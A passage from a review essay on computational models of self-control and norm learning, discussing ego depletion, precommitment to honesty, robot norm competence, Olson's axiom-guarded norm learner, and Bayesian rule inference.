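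Gomez and Sun say that neither difference in the human data was statistically significant, and they did not attempt a quantitative fit. Schmeichel, however, reported that controlling attention impaired later performance. The scoring method may explain the disagreement. Healey, Hasher and Danilova, in *The Stability of Working Memory* (2011), noted that the size of the effect in Schmeichel's related studies depended on how the score was calculated, and was sometimes small or non-significant.

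A further problem is that the simulation's parameters seem to give the two groups nearly equal control. If the video counts as one unit of time, the deficit falls to 0.46 in the group that ignored the words and to 0.64 in the other group, which should leave the second group with more control. But Gomez and Sun also give the second group a lower satisfaction value, 0.6 instead of 0.9, which cancels the advantage. With the same two levels of explicitness as before, the groups choose the explicit level 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, so the group that should be tired has very slightly more control. Gomez and Sun say the exact values are unimportant because the model is robust, but on these figures some other part of the simulation probably produced most of the gap in memory scores.

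Their other simulation is closer to temptation. Friese, Hofmann and Wänke (2008) had 85 people rate fruits and chocolates, and measured their implicit attitudes by how quickly they sorted pleasant and unpleasant items paired with pictures of each food. The participants then chose five of twenty items while remembering either one digit or eight. Among people remembering one digit, the number of chocolates chosen correlated 0.60 with the ratings and 0.12 with the implicit measure. Among those remembering eight, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.45, which suggests that people chose more by impulse when their minds were occupied.

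Clarion's correlations were 0.60 and 0.11 for one digit, and 0.23 and 0.45 for eight. This match is surprisingly close, because with only about 42 simulated people in each group, chance alone would often shift a correlation by 0.1 or more. It is probably due in part to how Gomez and Sun set up the simulated attitudes. They also assigned the levels of explicitness directly, from 0.7 to 1 for people with one digit and from 0.4 to 0.6 for people with eight. The simulation therefore shows that a mixture of rules and impulses can produce the pattern, but it does not test whether people choose the mixture by weighing effort against benefits.

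Neither simulation contains a moral norm. In 2018 Bretz and Sun used Clarion to compare two models of moral judgment. One followed Greene's idea of a conflict between emotion and reason, and the other derived judgments from people's drives. They reported that the drive-based model explained the findings used to support the conflict theory, along with a wider range of data. This is useful evidence that Clarion can model moral judgment, but it doesn't address temptation.

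A Clarion model of the hungry man would also have to separate control from explicit thought. He might be honest by habit but have explicit rules that include a good excuse for taking the sandwich, in which case raising explicitness would make him more likely to steal. Gomez and Sun avoid this problem in the food simulation by giving the explicit level a preference for healthy food and the implicit level a preference for chocolate. People may differ in whether they are honest by default, and brain studies have examined this possibility.

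### Does self-control run down?

Schmeichel's experiment belongs to a large literature on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. The best-known explanation is Roy Baumeister and colleagues' strength model, in which self-control draws on a limited resource and tires like a muscle. Clarion replaces the resource with motivation, but this is an improvement only if people do get worse at self-control after using it.

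The evidence for the ego-depletion effect once looked overwhelming. A meta-analysis of 198 experiments found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists would call moderate to large. But the typical experiment had only about 27 people in each group, as Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016) point out in *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*. Small studies produce erratic results, and if journals mostly publish the positive ones, the average will be too high. *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* reports that when a later meta-analysis corrected for this bias, the effect was no longer different from zero.

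Lurquin and colleagues repeated the part of Schmeichel's experiment that used equations, with the standard interview video and 200 students, and preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. Students who had ignored the words later recalled 39% of the items on the memory test in the right order, and the others recalled 36%. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction from what depletion predicts. Taken alone, this is only weak evidence for no effect, since the data were about 2.4 times as likely if depletion did not exist as under the alternative they tested. But *An updated meta-analysis of the ego depletion effect* also found no significant effect of the attention video across a fairly large number of experiments.

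Two larger projects using other tasks were also discouraging, with average effects close to zero. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested more than 2,000 participants across 23 laboratories, and Vohs and colleagues (2021) tested about 3,500 across 36. However, *Ego Depletion Reduces Attention Control* (Garrison, Finley and Schmeichel, 2019) reports two preregistered experiments, with more than 1,000 people in total, in which participants who had exercised self-control on a writing task then made more errors on tests of attention, including the Stroop task. Baumeister (2018) maintains that the weight of the evidence still favours the strength model. Any general effect is probably small and clearer on some tasks than others.

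Healey and colleagues found a big drop after the video, though in only 38 students. Those who had ignored the words recalled 54.3% of the items on the memory test, against 69.8% for the rest. The researchers then changed the materials. Ignoring words made people worse at remembering words but not arrows, and the reverse was true for ignoring arrows. A demanding eye-movement task that used neither words nor arrows had no effect on either memory test. Healey and colleagues concluded that the match between the two tasks caused the drop, not a depleted resource. Their results are just as hard to explain with Clarion, because a general loss of motivation should make people worse at both memory tests.

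Experiments that changed people's reasons for trying give the cost-benefit view more support. Muraven and Slessareva found in *Mechanisms of Self-Control Failure* that people who had already exerted self-control did better on a further test if they believed their efforts would help others or benefit themselves. We would expect this if people weigh effort against its rewards. A defender of the strength model can reply that people save a limited resource for what matters most, and Muraven and Slessareva thought that depletion and motivation act together. The theory of Shenhav and colleagues does not depend on depletion, because effort can have a cost even if that cost stays the same all day.

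### Preferences that reverse with time

Cost-benefit theories have trouble explaining why people often make choices that they had decided against beforehand and later regret. Under these theories, a hungry man who weighs his options and eats a sandwich has made the best choice by his own standards. One explanation for the change of mind and the regret is that people's preferences change as a reward gets closer.

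In hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A after a delay D has the present value V = A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose someone with k = 0.2 per day can choose between £50 in 20 days and £100 in 30 days. Today the £50 is worth 50/5 = £10 and the £100 is worth 100/7, or about £14.30, so the larger sum looks better. On day 20 the £50 is available immediately and worth its full amount, while the £100 is still ten days away and worth only about £33.30. The preference reverses on day 15, when both are worth £25. Someone who discounted by a fixed percentage per day would never change their mind like this, because both sums would gain value at the same rate as they approached.

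A person who foresees the reversal has a reason to act on day 0 by giving up the option of taking the £50. Economists and psychologists call this precommitment. It needs less effort than resisting the £50 on day 20, because on day 0 he still prefers the larger sum.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish showed in 2010 that most reinforcement-learning models of hyperbolic discounting cannot precommit. A likely reason is that many such models pass value back from each situation to the one before it as a single number. In the example above, a free choice on day 20 is worth £50 to the agent and a forced wait is worth £33.30. From day 0, the agent discounts both numbers by the same amount, so the free choice still looks better and the agent never binds itself.

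Kurth-Nelson and Redish built the agent from many small learners, each of which discounts future rewards at its own fixed rate. The average of their discount curves is roughly hyperbolic. When a reward is close, the fast-discounting learners strongly affect the agent's choice, but over a long delay their values shrink almost to nothing and the slow-discounting learners dominate. The agent can therefore commit in advance to a larger, later reward, even though it would take the smaller, sooner one if it were still free to choose when that reward was close. The model also predicts that impatient people may be either more or less likely than patient people to precommit, depending on how far ahead they get the chance.

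Christodoulou, Banfield and Cleanthous, also in 2010, divided the agent differently. They had a short-sighted and a far-sighted neural network, meant to represent lower and higher brain systems, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers represented precommitment by changing the payoffs, and larger changes led the networks to cooperate more. But the networks did not choose these changes, so Kurth-Nelson and Redish's agent, which chooses whether to bind itself, comes closer to self-control.

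### Binding oneself to honesty

Both models concern the agent's own rewards. In *Commitment To Honesty*, Ojima and Ikeda (2025) applied the idea to a moral temptation. They had 2,077 adults in Japan play 18 rounds of rock-paper-scissors online against a computer. Participants chose a hand in their heads, saw the computer's hand, and then reported what they had chosen, so they could cheat without anyone knowing. A win earned 6 yen and a tie earned 3 yen.

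Some participants could also report their own hand before seeing the computer's, which made cheating impossible in that round. One group of 528 had this option in every round, a control group of 524 never had it, and the remaining 1,025 had it in half of their rounds.

Honest players should win a third of the time. The control group reported wins in 46.7% of rounds, so its members reported roughly one in five of their non-winning hands as wins. The group that always had the option reported wins in 38.1% of rounds. Its excess over a third was 4.8 percentage points, compared with about 13.4 in the control group, a reduction of 64%.

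Ojima and Ikeda explain this with a model in which a lie brings 1 unit of guilt and the prize has a temptation value γ. People who can't commit in advance lie when γ is greater than 1. If they can commit, they decide whether to do so a step earlier, when the guilt and the prize are both still to come, so they discount the guilt by a factor δ and the temptation by a factor β. They commit to honesty when δ is greater than β × γ. For example, if γ is 1.5, δ is 0.9 and β is 0.5, a person would lie if left free, because 1.5 is greater than 1, but would accept the commitment, because 0.9 is greater than 0.75. If γ were 2, β × γ would be 1, so the same person would decline the commitment and lie.

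As the model predicts, participants who declined the option more often also won more often in rounds without it. Among those who declined it at least six out of nine times, having the option did not reduce suspicious wins. Almost any theory would predict this too, since people who intend to cheat have a reason to keep the opportunity open. A more distinctive result is that participants who scored low on the cognitive reflection test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers, cheated most without the option, and the option reduced their cheating the most. Ojima and Ikeda take low scores as a sign of impulsiveness, and their theory implies that commitment should help impulsive people in particular.

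The protection also wore off, as declining the option in one round made people more likely to decline it in the next. Participants who had the option in only half of their rounds reported wins in 41.4% of those rounds, compared with 38.1% for people who always had it. Ojima and Ikeda suggest that the rounds without the option gave these participants practice in cheating.

The experiment shows quite convincingly that the option reduced cheating, but it is less clear that people used it to control themselves. Participants read only that they could report their hand now or on the next page, with no mention of honesty or commitment. Some might have reported at once to save a step, and so lost the chance to cheat without meaning to give it up. Ojima and Ikeda considered whether people used the option to look honest to a possible observer. If so, it should have reduced cheating most among participants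 who thought false reports were unethical, and it did not. But they asked for participants' ethical views after the game, when those who had cheated had a motive to call it acceptable.

Ojima and Ikeda did not preregister the study or measure anyone's γ, β or δ, so the experiment supports the direction of the model's predictions but not its equations. The stakes were also tiny, at most 108 yen for winning every round. Higher stakes would increase the temptation both to cheat and to keep the opportunity to cheat. In an experiment by Caliari and Soraperra, which Ojima and Ikeda cite, people chose between a supervised lottery and an unsupervised one they could manipulate. Very few chose supervision when the unsupervised lottery promised a higher return, so many people who would accept a free safeguard against their own dishonesty may be unwilling to give up money for one.

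## Norms as explicit rules taught by a community

Ojima and Ikeda's players could bind themselves to honesty only because they had already learned that false reports are wrong. Models of self-control mostly take such standards as given. One account of their origin is that communities teach rules to newcomers, who store them in a form they can state and reason about. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) sets out what such a rule must contain and how a person or a robot could learn it. The computer scientist Taylor Olson later built a program that learns norms from what people say.

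### What a learner has to store

Malle and colleagues use the definition of a norm given earlier, which requires that a community both follow the norm and demand it. A person has the norm in mind only if he knows this, and complies with it only if this is why he follows it. A man who leaves a sandwich alone because he has just had lunch is therefore not complying with a norm. Oddly, neither is someone who has internalised a norm so fully that he would keep to it if everyone else gave it up, so the definition fits newcomers to a community better than people with settled moral convictions.

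Malle and colleagues describe six properties of human norms. Norms come in three types: prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions. In a robot's planner, a prescription would create a goal, a permission would leave an existing goal in place, and a prohibition would stop the robot from pursuing one. Checking every possible action against every prohibition would take far too much computation, so Malle and colleagues suggest that a robot should mainly follow the prescriptions for its current situation, and ask a person when a goal is not among them.

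Norms also depend on context. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the prescriptions they gave applied to only one scene. This figure excludes prohibitions, some of which, such as the one against hitting people, may well hold almost everywhere. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues later compared prescriptions and prohibitions in *Cognitive properties of norm representations* by showing people pictures of scenes and asking them either to produce norms or to judge a series of candidates.

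Researchers do not know how a context brings its norms to mind. A learner might notice a till, price labels and staff, conclude that this is a shop, and then recall the norms for shops. Or each feature might evoke its own norm, so that a price label alone is enough to suggest paying. In that case, a plate of cheese cubes with cocktail sticks would suggest that people may help themselves, whether it was in a shop or at a party.

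The third property is prevalence. Among the eight norms that people gave most often for a scene, agreement ranged from 94% to 21%. These percentages seem to be the share of people who stated a norm, which may differ from the share who follow it. The fourth property is that normative demand comes in degrees, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Demand usually rises with prevalence, but when a community's norms are changing, people may keep demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do.

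The fifth property is that people settle conflicts between norms partly by how strongly the community demands each one. The sixth is that the norms for a context form a network, probably with a core of widely shared norms and a looser periphery. People shown a scene tended to mention more prevalent norms first, as expected if they started from the core.

Malle and colleagues write a norm as D(A, C), a number between 0 and 1 for an action A in a context C, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. Taking unpaid food might score 0.05 in a shop and 0.5 at a party. They also mention a proposal to represent prevalence as a confidence interval around the number. A learner needs to distinguish disagreement, ignorance and permission, and a single number with an interval does not do this well. If half of a community holds that visitors must take off their shoes and the other half holds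 that they must not, the average is 0.5, which looks like permission although nobody in the community grants it. The interval would be wide, but it would also be wide if the learner had met only a few people.

### How strongly people demand a norm

Malle and colleagues describe most of these data as preliminary, but Malle later tested the idea of graded demand in four studies, reported in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*. In the first study, participants ranked 23 expressions from most to least strongly prohibited, or from most to least strongly prescribed. Agreement on the order would suggest that words such as "discouraged", "unacceptable" and "forbidden" differ in strength and are not just loose synonyms. The average correlation between one person's ranking and the group's was 0.76 for prohibitions and 0.60 for prescriptions.

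In the second study, nearly 400 other people rated a similar set of expressions from 1 to 10, and their average ratings correlated 0.98 with the earlier average ranks. The prohibitions ranged from "frowned upon" through "unacceptable" and "barred" to "forbidden", and the prescriptions from "appropriate" through "expected" and "insisted on" to "required". Malle eventually derived a scale with five levels of prohibition and five of prescription.

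This is good evidence that English speakers share a graded vocabulary, so a parent or a local can tell a learner how much a norm matters by choosing the right word. The evidence that people store a strength with each norm is less direct, because participants judged the words without applying them to actions. The studies also don't show that a hungry man is more likely to resist something "forbidden" than something "frowned upon".

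### Choosing the least costly violation

Sometimes every available action breaks some norm. Bello and Bridewell suggested that an agent could rank conflicting norms by their source. Malle and colleagues prefer to use normative demand, and they cite an algorithm by Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz. The algorithm represents norms as formulas in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The agent plans in a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to new situations with given probabilities. It tries to obey as many norms as it can and to minimise the total penalty for the violations that remain. The penalty is larger for stronger norms and longer violations.

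Suppose a care-home robot has one norm against entering bedrooms uninvited, with a weight of 3, and another requiring it to deliver medicine by eight o'clock, with a weight of 1. Each minute of violation adds the norm's weight to the robot's penalty. At eight, the resident is still asleep. Going in would take two minutes and add 6. If the resident will sleep for another 30 minutes, waiting would add 30, so the robot should go in. If the resident will wake in four minutes, waiting would add only 4, so the robot should wait, although it would be breaking a norm for longer. If the two wake times are equally likely, the expected penalty for waiting is 17, so the robot should go in.

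A program like this can explain its choice by naming the norms and their weights. However, because it adds up the weights of violations, enough trivial violations outweigh a grave one. If jumping a queue has a weight of 1 per minute and assault a weight of 1,000 per minute, the program would choose a one-minute assault over 1,001 minutes of jumping queues. Most people would refuse to commit the assault however much queue-jumping it avoided, so normative demands probably can't always be added up and traded off in this way.

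### Four kinds of evidence

A learner can find out about norms from instructions, other people's behaviour, the consequences of that behaviour, and approval and disapproval. Malle and colleagues think none of these is enough.

Instructions are the most direct way to teach a norm. "Everybody here makes a donation" indicates how common the behavior is, and a word such as "required" indicates that the community demands it. But people rarely state norms aloud or put them on signs, and when they do, they leave out much of the context. For example, "Don't take food that isn't yours" doesn't mention the exception for free samples, such as cheese cubes on sticks.

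Examples of behaviour are much easier to find. A newcomer to a cafeteria can see whether people clear their own tables, and children start to infer norms from other people's actions at the age of two or three. Prescriptions are easier to learn this way than prohibitions, because someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing an observer would notice. In the earlier example of the conference sandwiches, the stranger learned something from people who walked past only because the stranger already expected most of them to take one if the food was free. Programs that use probability to infer rules from examples depend on such expectations.

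Behaviour can also reflect desires. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many people queue for it, but only the queueing is a norm. One clue is that people queue in much the same way but eat ice cream in many different ways.

The consequences of an action can also suggest that people are following a norm. Everyone in a queue for ice cream would rather have it at once, so each person who queues gives something up and benefits the others. To use this evidence, a learner must work out what people want and what they gave up. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no existing algorithm could do this.

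Disapproval clearly shows that someone has broken a norm, and its intensity shows roughly how much the norm matters. Approval is less informative, since people do not praise each other for standing in line. A community where nearly everyone behaves well is also the kind in which one would want a robot to learn norms, but it gives learners few chances to see disapproval.

Malle and colleagues recommend that designers give a robot initial norms for its role, which the robot would then revise through instruction, observation and requests for advice. By 2019, robots had already learned recipes from written text and new actions from spoken commands. Malle and colleagues are wary of letting robots learn norms by trial and error among people, because a robot would discover that an act violates a norm only after committing it. They also expect some human teachers to be malicious, but point out that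 children face the same problem.

### Learning from one speaker

Olson's program learns mainly from instruction. In *Learning Norms via NL Teachings*, Olson and Forbus start from Malle's definition of a norm and distinguish "you should not cheat" from "people often cheat". Their program stores norms in frames, with slots for the behaviour, the context, the evaluation and the prevalence. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) covers only what people believe one should do. It evaluates behaviour as obligatory, optional or impermissible, so it leaves out the degrees of demand that Malle measured.

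Even one speaker can be hard to follow, because people contradict themselves. Olson uses two rules of inference from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The first extends a prohibition to more specific acts, so "don't take food from the counter" also rules out taking the cheese. The second extends an obligation to more general acts, so someone who must help cook vegetables must help cook. That person need not help cook peppers in particular, since other vegetables would do.

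Both inferences are defeasible, meaning a later statement can cancel them. If the shopkeeper first says "don't take food from the counter" and then "you may take the cheese", the learner keeps the general prohibition and makes an exception for the cheese. If she says these in the opposite order, the learner concludes that the cheese is now forbidden too.

Programmers have often added a separate principle that the more specific norm takes precedence. Olson proves that this system doesn't need one, because the latest statement takes precedence whenever statements really conflict. "You must cook on Monday" and "helping to cook is optional" are compatible, even if they seem to conflict, because one can cook without helping anyone. The proof concerns the logic, though, and people may not always talk this way. A shopkeeper who offers the cheese and then tells customers not to take food from the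 counter may well think the offer still stands. Similarly, lawyers often read a later general rule as leaving an earlier specific exception intact.

Olson and Roberto Salas-Damian tested a version of this method in SocialBot, a program that people can tell what they like and dislike and who may know about it. SocialBot reveals a preference only if it can derive that the person who holds it permits this. In one test dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He then tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, and adds that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the researchers count "I can't say" as the correct answer. SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 dialogues of this kind. Because the researchers wrote both the dialogues and the answers, the result shows that the program applies their rules reliably, but not that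 speakers mean what the rules imply. A real speaker in Plato's place might have meant the last remark to include Socrates.

### Combining what several people say

Olson uses the theory of belief functions, developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, to learn what a whole community believes. The possible answers for each action and context are obligatory, optional and impermissible. The learner represents a statement by distributing a total "mass" of 1 over sets of these answers. If somebody says "you don't have to wear shoes", the learner assigns mass to the set {optional, impermissible}, because the speaker could mean either. If the learner partly doubts the statement, it assigns the doubted share to the set of all three answers, which represents ignorance.

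The learner combines two statements with Dempster's rule:

m(c) = Σ m₁(a) × m₂(b) / (1 − K), summed over all pairs of sets a and b whose overlap is c

K is the total of the products for pairs with no overlap, where the two statements contradict each other.

Suppose two people say that taking food from the counter is impermissible, and the learner considers the first 0.8 reliable and the second 0.6. The first statement puts 0.8 on "impermissible" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The second puts 0.6 on it and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The statements do not contradict each other, so K is 0. The mass on "impermissible" becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 remains uncommitted. The second person's statement strengthens the case even though she is less reliable. This assumes that the two speak independently. If the second is only repeating the first, the mass on "impermissible"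 should stay at 0.8.

In Olson's own example, a visitor to an imaginary island wants to know whether people there must wear shoes in public. Karli, chatting freely in a library, says that they need not, and the visitor considers her 0.9 reliable. Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put shoes on, and the visitor considers him only 0.3 reliable. The contradiction has a mass of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which the rule removes before dividing the remaining masses by 0.73. This leaves about 0.86 on "not obligatory", 0.04 on "obligatory" and 0.10 uncommitted. A Bayesian would need prior probabilities to divide the 0.86 between "optional" and "impermissible", and Olson doubts that a stranger could have justified ones.

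The theory gives two figures for each answer or set of answers. Belief is the mass that directly supports it, and plausibility is all the mass compatible with it. The program infers that a community holds a norm when the average of the two is at least 0.9. On the island, belief in "not obligatory" is 0.86 and plausibility is 0.96, so the average is 0.91, just above the threshold.

One speaker with a reliability of 0.8 is enough to reach this threshold, because belief is then 0.8 and plausibility is 1. A visitor could therefore attribute a norm to a whole island after hearing it from one such speaker.

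Dempster's rule also turns a modest majority into near certainty. Suppose 100 people speak, all with a reliability of 0.6, and 60 of them call an act impermissible while 40 call it optional. The combined mass on "impermissible" exceeds 0.9999, which leaves almost none for "optional". Olson requires that no speaker's opinion disappear completely, but any support above zero is enough to meet this requirement. Dempster's rule suits witnesses to a single fact, such as whether a shop is open, but a community's morality is often not a single fact. A learner needs to know about the 40 to predict what the next person will say. Malle and colleagues' prevalence parameter is meant to record this kind of information.

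The reliabilities also need a source. Olson hypothesizes that people ask themselves how often they would say what they really think in the speaker's position, and assume that others are similar. This is plausible for people, but a program has no such experience to draw on. In the main experiment, Olson set the reliability of every statement to 0.9.

### A moral check before adoption

Knowing what a community believes is different from adopting its beliefs. Olson points to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and became racist and misogynistic within a day. Olson argues that a program that adopts whatever its community tells it can be right only by luck, because different teachers could easily have taught it the opposite. Olson applies this argument to all programs that learn morality purely from other people's judgments, including language models.

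Olson's remedy is a small set of moral axioms that the program does not learn. To evaluate a norm, the program first tries to derive a verdict from the axioms and its knowledge of the world. If it succeeds, it adopts that verdict whatever people say. Otherwise, it adopts the community's belief. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) gives the example of kicking a dog. The program has an axiom against harming an agent, and its knowledge base implies that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it. A prohibition on an act also applies to more specific forms of that act, so the program concludes that kicking a dog is impermissible, no matter how many people recommend it.

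The check resembles a distinction that psychologists have studied in children. In the moral-conventional task, an experimenter describes a transgression, such as a child hitting his brother or a boy going into the girls' bathroom. The experimenter asks whether the act is all right, why it is bad, and whether it would be all right if an authority said so. People tend to say that an authority's permission would make conventional transgressions all right, but not moral ones. Lawrence Kohlberg thought that children develop this distinction in stages, from fear of punishment, through conformity, to principle. Elliot Turiel argued that even young children make it, because they see that hitting hurts someone, whereas entering the wrong bathroom only breaks a rule.

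### The inverted world

Olson tested the program on 133 transgressions from earlier studies of this task. Removing repetitions left 109, of which 34 were moral and 75 conventional. The program received ordinary statements of the norms in a "normal world" and reversed ones in an "inverted world", where people said one should hit others, talk back to teachers and eat with one's fingers. The inverted world replaced the question about authority. A good learner should accept the inverted conventions but reject the inverted moral norms.

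Olson compared the program with a copy that had no moral reasoner. The full version had seven axioms. Six were prohibitions, against restricting someone's freedom, unfairness, blocking access to necessary resources, harm, lying and breaking agreements. The seventh was an obligation to help others. In the normal world, both versions answered all 109 questions about permissibility correctly. The results in the inverted world were:

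| | With moral reasoner | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Moral norms judged correctly | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Inverted conventions adopted | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The simpler version's scores were predictable because it accepts the statements it is given, and at a reliability of 0.9 it needs only one. The full version's 28 correct answers are more informative, and for 26 of them it also gave the justification Olson had expected. In one of the other two cases, it classed coercing someone with a gun as harm instead of as a restriction of freedom, which is a defensible answer.

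The program correctly judged all 27 norms that depended on prohibitions but failed on six of the seven that depended on the duty to help. When people told it not to help someone who was injured, it accepted this norm. It did so because its logic passes obligations only from specific actions to general ones, so "help others" does not imply "help this injured person". Olson compares this with Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which specify exactly what to do or avoid, and imperfect duties, which leave room for judgment. More specific axioms, such as one about helping people who are unconscious, would fix some of these failures. A program could also reason that leaving an injured person in the street causes harm, but Olson has not yet built one that does.

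The program would not invert one convention, the one about talking back to a teacher, because its knowledge base linked talking back to harm. Olson counts this as an error, but some children would probably give the same answer, and Malle suggests that moral and conventional norms may be two ends of a continuum. A program that relies on its axioms for some norms and on its neighbours for the rest needs a sharper boundary between the two kinds than a continuum provides.

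The program reproduces a known pattern, which is the weakest kind of evidence for a model of human psychology. Part of the match comes from how Olson labeled the test cases. When earlier studies disagreed about whether a transgression was moral or conventional, Olson chose the label that agreed with the axioms. Olson did not compare the program's answers with those of individual children, or with the age at which children begin to draw the distinction.

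### Do the axioms assume what should be learned?

One objection is that the program resists bad teaching only because a programmer gave it the right answers in advance. Olson's version is that the axioms are just more testimony, given a higher status because they come from the programmer. If the programmer had been raised in the inverted world, the program would retain inverted morals just as firmly.

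Olson replies that the axioms are few and abstract, and so depend less on any one society than thousands of specific judgments do. The people who write them could also follow John Rawls's advice and choose principles as if they did not know their own place in society. Olson admits that this may deflect the objection without refuting it.

The reply is reasonably strong for engineering, since Malle and colleagues also want robots to begin with some norms, and seven axioms are easier to inspect and debate than a large body of training data. But to connect the axioms with the test cases, Olson had to add 120 facts and 20 rules to an already large knowledge base, including a rule that banishing someone for being disabled is discriminatory. Many moral disagreements are about connections like this one. People who agree that harm is wrong still argue about what counts as harm, and even a surgeon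 who cuts a willing patient breaks the harm axiom as Olson wrote it.

The objection is more serious for a theory of how people learn norms. Children may be born with something like an aversion to harm, but we cannot find out whether they are from a program that starts with the axiom. Turiel's account suggests how they could learn the axiom instead. A child who hits another and sees him cry has evidence that hitting is bad, regardless of what adults say. Olson's program cannot use such evidence from consequences because it learns its norms from statements.

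## Norms as rules inferred from examples

Olson's program learns from what people say. A learner can also watch people and infer the rule that best explains what they do and whom they scold, as the stranger at the conference did with the unattended sandwiches. Psychologists and computer scientists have built several Bayesian models of this kind of learning. Each model starts with a list of candidate rules and their prior probabilities.

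### Why learners prefer narrow rules

People draw fine moral distinctions that nobody seems to have taught them. For instance, most people who think it wrong to steal do not think it equally wrong to let somebody else steal. Some psychologists trace such distinctions to emotion, and others to an innate "moral grammar" modelled on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) offered a third explanation based on the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. According to this principle, when several rules fit the same examples, each example is stronger evidence for the rule that covers the fewest cases, and that rule's advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

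Suppose a new shop assistant hears the manager object three times to someone taking food without paying. One candidate rule forbids only taking the food and covers four kinds of case, such as eating it at the counter or slipping it into a bag. A broader rule also forbids letting other people take it and covers eight kinds. The three objections fit both rules. If they are a random sample of violations, each has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. The probability of all three is then 1/64 under the narrow rule and 1/512 under the broad one, a ratio of 8 to 1 in favor of the narrow rule. An assistant who initially considered the two rules equally likely would now give the narrow rule a probability of 8/9.

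This result depends heavily on the assumption about sampling. Failing to stop a thief is harder to notice than stealing, so even under the broad rule, nine out of ten objections might be to taking. Each example would then favour the narrow rule by only 10 to 9, and three examples by about 1.4 to 1.

In *Learning social rules* (2016), Nichols's team tested the idea by showing participants examples of violations and asking them to judge new cases. When the examples showed someone's action causing an outcome, participants extended the rule to similar actions with other outcomes, but not to people who had failed to prevent an outcome. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single example was enough to produce this pattern. In the shop, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, which would leave much doubt, so the participants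 probably expected a narrow rule from the start.

That expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it. On their account, most of the rules people meet prohibit acts, so people form an "overhypothesis", a general belief about what rules are like, and apply it to each new rule. Experiments with adults cannot easily distinguish these explanations, because adults have been learning rules for decades.

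Nichols, in *Rational rules* (2021), uses statistical learning to explain other features of morality, including why people think some rules hold everywhere and others only locally. May recounts Nichols's comparison with the seasons in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023). An Australian child learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in films call it a summer month, and concludes that both are right for their own hemisphere. In the same way, disagreement about marrying cousins suggests a rule that depends on local standards, while consensus about stealing suggests a universal one. May objects that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. The size principle allows for broad rules if learners encounter examples of them, but a full theory would have to show that children encounter enough examples.

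### Hibbles and Glerks

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle on a different question, whether a rule applies to everyone or to one group. Participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon, for example. A video highlighted four ribbon-wearers from one group and labelled each "against the rule". Participants then judged whether other inhabitants were breaking the rule.

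The researchers varied the share of the population that belonged to the group in the video. If the rule applied to everyone, four violations all from a small minority would be a suspicious coincidence, while four from a large majority would be unremarkable. If people simply assumed that each group has its own norms, the group's size should have made no difference.

The probability of the examples under each rule is (1/size)⁴, where size is the share of the population that the rule covers. With a 20% minority, an ideal learner with no prior preference would therefore favour the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. The table shows how often an ideal learner and the 480 adults would apply the rule to someone outside the sample's group. In the last row, the island had only one group, so the researchers asked about other newcomers.

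| Share of population in the sampled group | Ideal learner | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% |

The adults' answers changed in the predicted direction but much less than the ideal learner's. Partington and colleagues attribute the gap to a prior that favours inclusive rules, but no single prior fits all the conditions with two groups. It would have to favour the inclusive rule by about 240 to 1 in the 20% condition, 10 to 1 in the 50% condition and 2 to 1 in the 80% condition.

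Another possibility is that people gave the examples too little weight. A learner who started with even odds and counted all four examples as 0.6 of one example would apply the rule to the other group 28%, 40% and 47% of the time. This is very close to what the adults did, but it would not explain the 70% on the island with one group. Perhaps participants treated the four violations in one video as a single example. The study cannot settle this because it always used four violations, so it did not test whether the preference for the narrow rule grows exponentially with each example.

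The researchers also tested 120 children. When the violations came from a 20% minority, 7- and 8-year-olds applied the rule to the other group 38% of the time, not significantly more than adults. The 5- and 6-year-olds did so 66% of the time, and their judgments did not depend on the group's size, though the rules they stated did to some extent. These results fit poorly with the view that children are tribal from the start, and with a theory in which the youngest learners, who have met the fewest rules, should rely most on the evidence in front of them.

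### Telling norms from desires

The participants on the island knew which acts broke the rule because the experimenters told them. A newcomer to a cafeteria who sees a man carry his tray across the room isn't told whether he is following a norm or just likes tidying up. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people separate the two explanations by assuming that everyone in a setting shares its norms, while desires vary from person to person.

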